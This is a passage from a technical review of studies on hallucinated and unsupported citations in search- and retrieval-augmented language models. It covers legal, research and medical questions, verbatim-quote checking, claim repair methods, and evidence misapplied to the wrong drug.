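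Confirming a holding usually means reading the decision, and Magesh and colleagues warn that checking every statement by hand could cancel out the time a tool saves. There is less to check when an argument depends on only a few precedents, as most of the argument in *Farris* seems to have done. Howe would have needed to read only two decisions to learn that the court had upheld the sentence increase in *Washington* and that the defendant in *Anthony* had admitted his role.

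Reading the cited cases still doesn't show what a brief should have argued. In Harvey's test, the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A brief can have these faults even if every case it cites is valid and correctly described.

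## Answers from web search: real sources and unsupported claims

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can search the web before they answer and link to the pages they used. Developers can switch this search off, so researchers can ask the same model the same questions with and without it. The Stanford test of legal tools did not include this comparison. Most of the sources in these experiments are research papers, guidelines and web pages, not records of past cases.

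### The same questions with and without search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 950 questions that call for detailed, checkable answers. It has 250 questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half are about obscure papers with 5 to 30.

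A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To save money, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 on programming, for a total of 500 per model.

For the three fields with citations, a program selects up to five cited claims from each answer. It searches the web for each source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and extracts the passages closest to the claim. An LLM judge then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated.

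Both tests are strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if one year or page number is wrong, so this category includes more than fabricated sources. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires questions to have answers that don't change over time.

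Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for software packages or functions that don't exist. One such error makes the whole answer fail.

Two graduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about support, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. Because the judge and the students disagreed on about one support decision in eight, the true failure rates could be several points higher or lower. This uncertainty matters less when the same judge compares one model with and without search.

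The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, or of whole answers for programming. GPT-5.2 is the version that reasons before answering.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
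| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate, a drop of 29.8 percentage points, and lowered GPT-5.2's by 15.6 points, or 29%. Most of Claude's improvement came from research papers and medical guidelines, where it had failed on more than 80% of claims without search.

Two rates rose slightly with search, Claude's on programming by 3.3 points and GPT-5.2's on legal cases by 2.1 points. These increases could easily be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate varied between 25.7% and 33.5% when only the length of its reasoning changed.

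Both models are now well behind the best available. Newer and larger models in the same families generally hallucinated less in this test, so current models probably do too. That pattern doesn't show how much search would still help them.

### Fewer bad references, many unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and support failures separately for the research questions. The last row of this table is calculated from their figures by subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate, which leaves the claims that had a correct reference but were not supported by it.

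| Percentage of claims on research papers | Claude, no search | Claude, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference failed | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| The source did not support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| The reference was correct but the claim was unsupported | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Web search cut the rate of bad references by about four-fifths for both models, with a drop of 31.6 percentage points (82%) for Claude and 21.7 points (77%) for GPT-5.2. Its effect on claims that the cited source didn't support differed much more between the models. These failures fell by 54.4 points (65%) for Claude but only 22.2 points (30%) for GPT-5.2.

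Even that smaller improvement came mostly from the disappearance of bad references, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference but no support from it fell only from 47.2% to 46.2% with search. Because many more claims now had a real source, the unsupported ones made up a somewhat smaller proportion of the claims with real sources.

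One cause was that the models often could not read the papers they cited, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They could find the right paper and then write details they had not read in it. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which they think explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, Claude's lower rate may be due as much to easier sources as to more careful reading.

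A system that searches repair notes or tickets avoids this problem because it can put the whole note in the prompt. Web tools could reduce the problem by giving the model the full document. Requiring an exact quotation for each claim, which the next section covers, would also reveal when a model hadn't seen the text.

Long conversations can make this problem worse, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers and it may rely on them. In tests without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers. The pump system had a similar problem when a wrong repair note became evidence for the next case.

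### Well-known facts

HalluHard's failure rates are high partly because its questions were chosen to be difficult. Models with search made few mistakes on easier tests, even in 2025. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. They cite an estimate that about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong, so there was little room for improvement.

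Search also had few errors to correct in long answers on well-documented subjects. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a test of such answers. These results are good evidence that fabrication is rare when many web pages state the same fact. They are weaker evidence about citations, because an answer can be correct even if the linked page doesn't support it.

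### 761,495 citations

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined citations in models' answers to real questions. In March and April 2026, they gave each of ten models from five companies the same 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. All the models had search switched on, so the resulting dataset, CiteTrace, shows how often citations failed but not how much search helped.

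The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers could download the cited page for 63.2% of them, and 761,495 remained after they removed unusable items such as fragments of code. GPT-4o-mini then compared the cited part of each answer with the page and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
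| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related material | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

By this count, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity because the answer did not reflect its source. Seo and colleagues don't count contradicted claims as failures because a reader who opens the page can at least find the subject of the claim there. That rule is lenient, since a page that contradicts a claim doesn't support it. Counting every citation without full support as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

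The researchers separately scored how well each source's type suited its subject. The judge labeled the page's subject and publisher, then the researchers looked up that combination in a grid of scores from 1 to 5. A government page scores 5 for medicine, while a company page scores 2 and a personal blog 1. For programming, a forum scores 5, because programmers test one another's answers there. A panel of 100 specialists rated the grid and largely agreed with it.

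A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure, and 27.1% of citations failed. In medicine, law and finance, the rate was 38.3%. The grid scores only the type of page, so a specialist's careful blog fails and an outdated government page passes. It also uses the subject of the page instead of the question, so an official page about the wrong disease would pass.

Models that give the same correct answer can differ widely in the quality of their citations. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed on fidelity. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

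### How far to trust the CiteTrace rates

GPT-4o-mini's fidelity labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 90.5% of a sample of 200. That is good for a small and rather old model, but it made all the labels, so any bias it has could affect every result.

The researchers could not download the pages for 36.8% of the citations, which is a larger source of uncertainty. About half of these pages were on sites that blocked the program or needed a full browser to display, and another quarter were PDFs or office files. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs were the hardest to download. This is plausible for source types, but they have no such evidence for fidelity because nobody compared the missing pages with the answers.

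The differences between companies are also less certain than they look. OpenAI's models failed to report the source faithfully in 43.8% of citations and chose an unsuitable type of source in 11.7%. For Anthropic's models, the rates were 12.9% and 31.3%. Seo and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between choosing good sources and reporting them faithfully.

Their method may exaggerate the trade-off. The program kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, or roughly 8,000 words, so a claim from later in a long report would look fabricated. GPT-5 took 59% of its citations from research papers and official institutions' documents, which are often long, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the researchers also assumed that each citation covered the two sentences before it, which may include a sentence the citation wasn't meant to support. Anthropic's system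 marked the text that each citation covered.

A comparison within one company avoids most of these problems. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model. The reasoning model also made fewer citations, and both models chose unsuitable types of source about equally often. But xAI's reasoning and ordinary models had nearly the same failure rates, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee more faithful citations.

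### When the model lacks the fact

Retrieval can improve an answer only if it supplies information the model didn't learn in training. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links, such as the link between a drug and the disease it treats. An AI agent turned each question into a database query and passed the results to the model that answered it.

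When the agent searched a public medical graph, its results changed four models' scores on medical exam questions by at most 1.4 points. A simpler search changed scores by at most 3.4 points in either direction. The agent's queries returned data 82% of the time, so failed searches don't explain the result. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training.

The researchers then invented drugs and diseases and put them in a new graph. On multiple-choice questions about these, the models scored 21% to 23% without the graph, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the graph, they scored 99% to 100%, an average gain of about 77 points. In a further test that mixed textbook facts with invented ones, the graph raised scores by 68 to 78 points on the invented facts but did not raise them on the textbook facts.

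The models were weaker than the versions now available, and the researchers work for the company whose database they tested, but a gain of 77 points is too large for either fact to explain. It is also a best case, because every answer was easy to look up in the graph. A program without any language model also scored 100%. The test measured correct choices, so it doesn't show how often a model would make something up in a written answer.

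Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts correctly without looking them up. Without the graph, the models named the right use for 13 drugs approved in 2026 about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names follow patterns. They nearly always failed on one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint of the rare blood cancer it treats.

HalluHard includes a related test of how models respond when they lack a fact. On 350 short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of the real ones, which makes it more likely to guess. Retrieval should prevent the most fabrication in cases like these, if the search finds the right document.

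These results are encouraging for systems that search a company's own repair notes or tickets. Such records are usually private, so the model could not have learned them in training. But the records don't supply the missing facts about a new case.

### When retrieval narrows the answer

Retrieval can also make a capable model's answers worse. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline phone app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The app searches 63,650 passages from 87 guidelines and other reference documents, then gives the best three to a small model.

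On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model's answers covered 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. About 16% of the answers were harmful either way. Ren also tested larger models on HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring rules written by physicians. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The larger drop is substantial, since models of about that size scored roughly 0.26 without retrieval.

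The HealthBench score mainly reflects how complete an answer is, so this loss suggests that the larger model left more out, not that it fabricated more. This is probably because models tend to stay close to the passages they receive, even when they have learned more than the passages contain. A larger model has learned more, so it would leave out more by doing this.

Two questions about the same patient got different answers because the search returned different passages. The first question described "severe nausea" in pregnancy. The search found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. The second question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". The search returned a definition, a student exercise and a general passage on treatment, and the answer said that "an antiemetic will be given", without naming one. Both answers were faithful to their sources, but only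 the first was much use to a midwife.

Ren looked for a way to ignore the search results when they were poor. The similarity score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, which was too unreliable to filter them. In a test with a different small model, the score did no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer.

### Where medical retrieval goes wrong

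Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, traced such failures through each stage of a medical RAG system. They had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the retrieved passages, citations and answers, using a list of 1,924 facts that good answers needed to include.

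The search was the weakest stage. It returned 16 passages per question, but only 21.8% of them contained a needed fact, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama). GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited about a quarter.

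Both models also cited sources that the search had not returned. These made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. In a sample checked by hand, 13.3% of GPT-4o's extra references and 77.2% of Llama's could not be found. If the sample was typical, about 1.5% of all GPT-4o's references and 27% of Llama's were fabricated. Checking identifiers against the search results would have blocked all the fabricated sources, but not the irrelevant citations.

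The answers were no more accurate with retrieval. The experts rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without it and 62.0% with it. Llama's figures were 39.5% and 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on factuality, so the results don't clearly show that retrieval made its answers worse.

The experts also judged statements correct more often when they cited a relevant passage than when they cited an irrelevant one. The rates were 94.0% and 85.3% for Llama, and 97.1% and 95.2% for GPT-4o. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had measured how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe.

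With retrieval, Llama was also less likely to include facts that the search missed. It included 39.4% of them, compared with 46.7% when it answered on its own. For facts that the search found and Llama cited, the share rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. This supports the idea that models narrow their answers to what the search returns.

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the search by having the model reason about the question first and by removing irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgments. On medical exam questions, the new system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, and it raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points compared with no retrieval.

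Retrieval did not help the strongest models. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on exam questions and 5.0 points on published case puzzles. The improved system recovered most of the loss but still scored 1.0 point below GPT-5.4 without retrieval in both tests. Like Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, the researchers think strong models have already learned most of what is in public medical texts. They expect retrieval to be more useful for new guidelines, a hospital's own procedures and a patient's records.

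Although the improved system was more accurate, many of its citations were still unsound. In a separate check of 27 cases, 36.3% of the retrieved passages that Llama cited were irrelevant, so they wouldn't have helped a clinician check the answer.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

The failure rates in these studies range from about 1% to more than 50%, but the rates measure different things. The table shows rates with retrieval or supplied text.

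| Study | What counts as a failure | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | The answer is wrong, or its sources don't support it | Answer | 17% to 33% |
| Fan and colleagues | The reference is wrong, or any part of the claim lacks support | Claim, or answer for programming | 30% and 38% |
| Seo and colleagues | The claim is missing from the page or only loosely related to it | Citation | 12% to 45% |
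| Kim and colleagues | The answer is not fully factual | Answer | 38% and 62% |
| Ren | The answer contradicts the supplied passages or adds to them | Answer | 1% to 7% |

A model's failure rate can be several times higher when counted per answer instead of per claim. If 5% of its claims fail independently, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

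Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on average 79.5% of the time in HalluHard without search, and on 12.3% of citations in CiteTrace with search. Comparing these figures would be a misleading way to measure the effect of search, because HalluHard used questions about difficult details and failed any claim with a single unsupported part, while CiteTrace used everyday questions and let exaggerated claims pass. The comparisons of one model with and without search are much more reliable, because the questions and the judge stay the same.

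Even a single set of answers can produce very different failure rates. Ren gave models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and checked whether their answers stayed within those passages. A detector flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 decided which of them contradicted or added to the passages. With the most detailed instructions, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, had the lowest failure rate, 0.97%.

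The detector could also miss failures, so GPT-5 reviewed 50 of the answers the detector had passed. From the results, Ren estimated that 96.0% of the same model's answers failed. The model's answers were long, and GPT-5 counted any clinical detail missing from the three supplied passages as an unsupported addition, even if it was medically sound.

Ren therefore dismisses the higher figure as merely a measure of length. That is reasonable when the concern is harm to patients, because a correct extra detail is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a midwife who checks an answer against its cited passages cannot confirm a detail missing from them, even if it is true.

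## Clinical answers required to quote guidelines word for word

Many of the web citations in the last section led to a real page that didn't contain the claim. One remedy is to require a verbatim quote from the source for every claim the model makes. A program then rejects any quote it can't find in the source. This is the strongest technical proposal against fabrication, because the check covers each claim separately and doesn't depend on another model's judgment. It also puts the evidence next to the claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a long document.

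GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), was an early system for answering with verbatim quotes. A program checked that each quote was verbatim, and human ratings taught the model which quotes supported an answer. Checking the wording of quotes is now close to solved, but teaching a model to choose quotes that support its answer is not.

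Two of the studies below tested models on clinical guidelines, so their results may not hold for records of past cases.

### What a matching quote proves

The most detailed test comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. Their program accepts a quote under any of three rules:

- An **exact** match appears in the cited section character for character.
- A **normalized** match appears there once the program ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, bullets, reference numbers and the style of dashes and quotation marks.
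- An **elided** match contains an ellipsis. The pieces on either side must appear in the section in the same order, and at least two of them must be ten characters or longer.

The elided rule can accept a quote that reverses a guideline's advice. If a guideline reads, "Treatment is recommended for adults with diabetes. It is not recommended for adults over 80," the quote "Treatment is recommended for ... adults over 80" would pass. This loophole hardly affected the results, because ten of the fourteen models used the rule for at most 0.1% of their quotes.

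If a quote exactly matches the stored text of the cited section, the model cannot have invented it or changed a dose inside it. The quote may still not support the claim, or the next sentence in the guideline may qualify it. The guideline itself may be wrong, out of date, or inapplicable to the patient.

Exact matching also doesn't catch errors in the stored text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the guidelines' figures and tables into words. If GPT-4o misread a number in a table, a model could quote the wrong number and still get an exact match.

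### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues used American guidelines on diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. The test was easier than real use because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

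One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, chose the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections. Differences in the results therefore come from how the models wrote and quoted, not from the search. In a separate check, this search found the subsection each question was based on about 92% of the time, compared with 80% for the top five results of an ordinary embedding search.

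The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short quote after each claim. The researchers then put every claim through three checks:

1. A citation follows the claim.
2. At least one of its quotes matches the source.
3. The matching quotes support every point in the claim.

An LLM judge made the third decision using only the question, the claim and the quotes. On 70 examples, it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time and with another 89% of the time.

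The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each check, for eight of the models. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Cited | Verified quote | Fully supported | Supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
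| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The stronger models almost never misquoted the guidelines. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotes passed, 99.5% of them as exact matches, and all 682 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotes were exact. A program that rejects false quotes would not have rejected any from either model.

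The check is more useful for weaker models. Only 69% of Haiku 4.5's quotes and 66% of GPT-4.1-mini's passed. GPT-4.1-mini also tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, where each one counted only for the claim just before it. When the researchers let a citation cover up to three claims, the share of the model's claims with a citation rose from 50% to 84%.

### Quotes that support only part of a claim

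Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had a verified quote. The judge found that the quotes fully supported 244 of these 645 claims, partly supported 399, and did not support two. It found no contradictions between Opus 5's claims and their quotes, and two among the 7,049 claims with verified quotes across all fourteen models.

Some quotes left out the details a clinician would most want to check. Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The claim was only partly supported, because the quote gave the dose and the purpose but didn't mention when to start. Similarly, GLM-5.2 gave doses for two cholesterol drugs, but its quote named the drugs without any doses.

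Of the 401 Opus 5 claims not fully supported by their quotes, 347 had added details like these. Most of the others were stronger than their quotes, for example by turning something doctors may consider into something they should do.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models had made up the added details by having DeepSeek V4 Flash look for them in the sections each model had read. A program confirmed that the passages DeepSeek returned were real. The search found the missing evidence for 316 of Opus 5's claims, which raised the share of its claims that were supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. The true share may be somewhat lower, because DeepSeek both found the passages and judged them sufficient.

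The search found no support for the added detail in 29 claims, or about 4% of Opus 5's total. These details are the most likely fabrications, although some may be correct facts from the model's memory. Opus 5 usually seems to have taken the added detail from the guideline and failed to quote it.

Long sentences made this more likely. GPT-5-mini's claims averaged 165 characters and its quotes 195, so one quote could often cover a whole claim. Opus 5's claims averaged about 240 characters. Among claims with verified quotes, 38% of Opus 5's had full support, compared with 77% of GPT-5.4's. Length explains only a small part of that gap, since Opus 5 would have reached only about 45% with GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths.

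The prompt's wording also affected the results. It asked for a "short" passage, which may have led models to quote only some of the evidence. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. Some of Opus 5's gain could be due to chance, since two more runs with the original prompt gave about 43%.

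Changing one instruction led to a large improvement, which suggests that much of the problem is fixable. A system could also run the search for missing evidence before showing an answer. Several of these models already have newer versions, which may quote more completely.

### Letting a program insert the text

A system can prevent misquotation if a program inserts every quotation from stored text. Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting* described a design in 2024 in which the model identifies a passage, and the program discards any quotation the model wrote and inserts the original. The screen shows the inserted text on a blue background and the model's own words on white.

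Invetech, which designs medical devices, tested the method on 60 questions. Hallucinations outside the quotes fell from 12% to 2%, a difference of about six answers. The company calls these results preliminary and warns that the model can still choose an irrelevant passage.

Commercial products now offer the same design. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for software developers, Claude points to places in the documents it receives, and the system extracts the text. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". In the current version, it warns developers who extract data that a value may come without a citation. The guarantee therefore covers only the citations that appear, not claims without one.

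*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) went further by having the model write none of the answer. The model receives a hospital guideline with numbered lines and returns only line numbers, and a program assembles the answer from those lines. Like CommentFinder's reuse of old review comments, this guarantees that people wrote every word.

Clinicians on the research team rated the answers to 96 questions about emergencies such as kidney failure and severe bleeding. They considered 62.5% of the answers "just right" in content and found no major omissions. Another 29% contained unnecessary material, and 4.2% were irrelevant. A second method, in which the model copied the smallest safe set of sentences, gave shorter answers, but 16.7% of them had major omissions.

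This comparison does not show that line numbers prevent omissions. The line-number prompt told the model to include every relevant line and to keep a line when in doubt, while the other prompt asked for as little as possible. The difference in omissions could come entirely from those instructions.

Including more text also means that a clinician in a hurry might miss the important line. The line-number answers in this test averaged 109 words, while the reference answers averaged 39. On national guidelines of about 5,200 words each, GPT-5-mini selected 441 words on average, compared with only 28 in the reference answers.

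Verbatim-RAG first extracts relevant sentences. A language model then writes only a template, such as a heading with blanks below it, and the program fills the blanks with those sentences. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, entered this system in a competition to answer questions using hospital patients' notes. Such notes are closer to a record of past actions than guidelines are.

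The system scored 42.0 overall, compared with 30.7 for the organizers' larger model, because it found more of the evidence. It cited 57% of the sentences that annotators considered essential, while the organizers' model cited 22%. But only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 72% for the organizers' model.

A template can make true sentences misleading, as it did in one of the system's answers. The model wrote the heading "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and the program placed three sentences from the notes below it. The first gave the reason, a ruptured aneurysm in the body's main artery. The third described how well the patient's wound was healing, which the heading presented as another reason for the operation.

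Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, so a model often summarized the filled template, and those answers were no longer fully verbatim.

Choosing the right text is difficult even without a template. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the method to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. They compared the words each extractor selected with those human annotators had highlighted in 100 retrieved passages. The best extractor, a small model trained for the task, had an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100, and the best general language model had 48.7.

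The annotators found the choice hard and partly subjective, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Still, 53 of the 100 passages contained nothing relevant to the query, and an extractor that selects text from one of them returns a real but unhelpful quotation. Recski and colleagues call the method "hallucination-free", which is accurate only in the narrow sense that LexisNexis used for its linked citations.

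### Training a model to copy

A model can also learn to copy more without a program forcing it to. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that among six models, those that copied more of the supplied text tended to make up less. They wrote three prompts that encourage copying:

- The first arranges sentences from the source without adding anything.
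- The second adds short phrases to connect the sentences.
- The third has the model revise its answer until it copies enough.

The strictest prompt stayed close to the source but often produced awkward text. The third gave a better balance.

The researchers then used answers from these prompts to train three small models to prefer copying. The training needed 365 questions with their source passages, compared with 18,000 for the strongest rival method.

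The main test, part of the FaithEval benchmark, uses passages that contain false statements. An answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The trained models scored between 89.3% and 92.8%, which was 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points higher than the best rival method for each model. On ordinary passages from other tests, training raised the models' average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7%.

The FaithEval gain means the trained models repeated false sources more often. This is useful when a model's memory is out of date and the record is right, but harmful when the record contains a mistake. In the pump example, such a model would be more likely to repeat the technician's mistaken note about the new bearing. Long and colleagues warn that copying can reproduce errors in the source.

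Their analysis of the models' internal signals suggests that the training worked mainly by making the models rely less on memory. The training does not guarantee accurate quotation, because the models still write every word. A system that needs that guarantee would have to check that each quotation matches the guideline text.

### What to do with a rejected claim

If the system had deleted every claim that lacked full support when checked, it would have removed 414 of Opus 5's 658 claims, including the 316 for which the later search found evidence.

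*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repair methods on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A language model checked each claim against the source. The first method deleted unsupported claims. The second replaced each one with the source fragment that shared the most words with it, and the third had a model rewrite it. The second and third methods deleted the claim if the new text failed a further check.

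Three LLM judges then looked for unsupported content in the repaired answers. The table uses the judgments of Llama-3.1-70B, which is from a different model family than the model that checked the claims.

| Repair | Answers judged to contain unsupported content | Claims kept, replaced or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 100% |
| Delete | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Replace with source text | 69.1% | 71.6% |
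| Rewrite | 70.5% | 79.3% |

Deletion looks best in the first column partly because a shorter answer has fewer claims that can be wrong. The other two judges ranked the methods in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable. Llama also found unsupported content in 78% of the original answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

The repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators had marked as clean. Where the researchers could compare the system's decisions with the annotations, 60% of the claims it marked as unsupported did not overlap with anything the annotators had marked. Some of these may be errors that the annotators missed, but a check this imprecise probably removes a lot of sound advice.

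Replacement can work well. In one answer, a model wrote that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source didn't support the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while replacement kept the part about the possible prison term.

Replacement failed in an answer about a restaurant. The program replaced an unsupported claim that the ambiance was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that their measures count this as content kept. The new sentence would also pass a text match, even though it doesn't describe the ambiance.

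## Real evidence applied to the wrong drug, patient or dispute

A suggestion can quote a real source accurately and still be wrong because the source doesn't fit the case, as with the dry bearing in the pump example. Researchers have measured a similar mistake in medicine, and others have tested whether comparing the new case with each old one improves decisions.

### Evidence about another drug

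Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied RAG systems that answer clinical questions in *Deceptive Grounding*. They found that a system asked about one drug sometimes presents evidence about another as if it concerned the first. They call this deceptive grounding, although the term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug, X, works against a type of lung cancer. The search finds little about X but returns a trial in which an older drug, Y, shrank tumors in 40% of patients. The system answers, "In a large trial, treatment shrank tumors in 40% of patients," and cites the trial. The trial exists and the figure is right, but the doctor will think X produced the result.

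Common checks of support compare each claim in an answer with the retrieved text. Here the claim passes because it matches the passage about Y almost word for word, and X is named only in the doctor's question, which this kind of check doesn't use. If the answer had named X, the claim would be unsupported, because the patients in that trial didn't receive X. A careful reader would notice, but a program might still pass the claim because everything else matches. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, such answers can score near-perfectly on faithfulness to the retrieved documents, with no detected hallucinations.

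The researchers tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several features of a test in combination to separate their effects. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. Models with extra medical training reached rates of up to 86.7%, and the researchers concluded that specialization makes the problem worse. Because these rates come from conditions that provoke the error, they don't measure how often a doctor would encounter it.

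In another experiment, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing one drug's results to another, but all the remaining failures were fabrications. A filter that deletes passages about the wrong drug could therefore replace a misapplied source with a fabrication, unless the system can also notify the doctor that it found nothing about the drug in question.

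The best evidence about ordinary use comes from a RAG system already in service. Caruzzo and colleagues tested it on 740 drug-disease pairs and found deceptive grounding in 7.8%. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been written about them, so the search returns more text about older, related drugs. A model is also least likely to have learned about new drugs in training, so the error was more common where doctors have the most reason to rely on retrieval.

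### Checking the name

Caruzzo and colleagues propose a further check that compares the drug in the question with the drug in the cited evidence. They tested it against human labels, weighting the labeled sample to represent the full set of answers. Of the answers the check flagged, 97.0% were bad (its precision), and it caught 98.7% of all bad answers. If 78 of 1,000 answers were bad, it would catch about 77 of them and wrongly flag two or three good ones. The researchers say that no existing evaluation framework includes this check.

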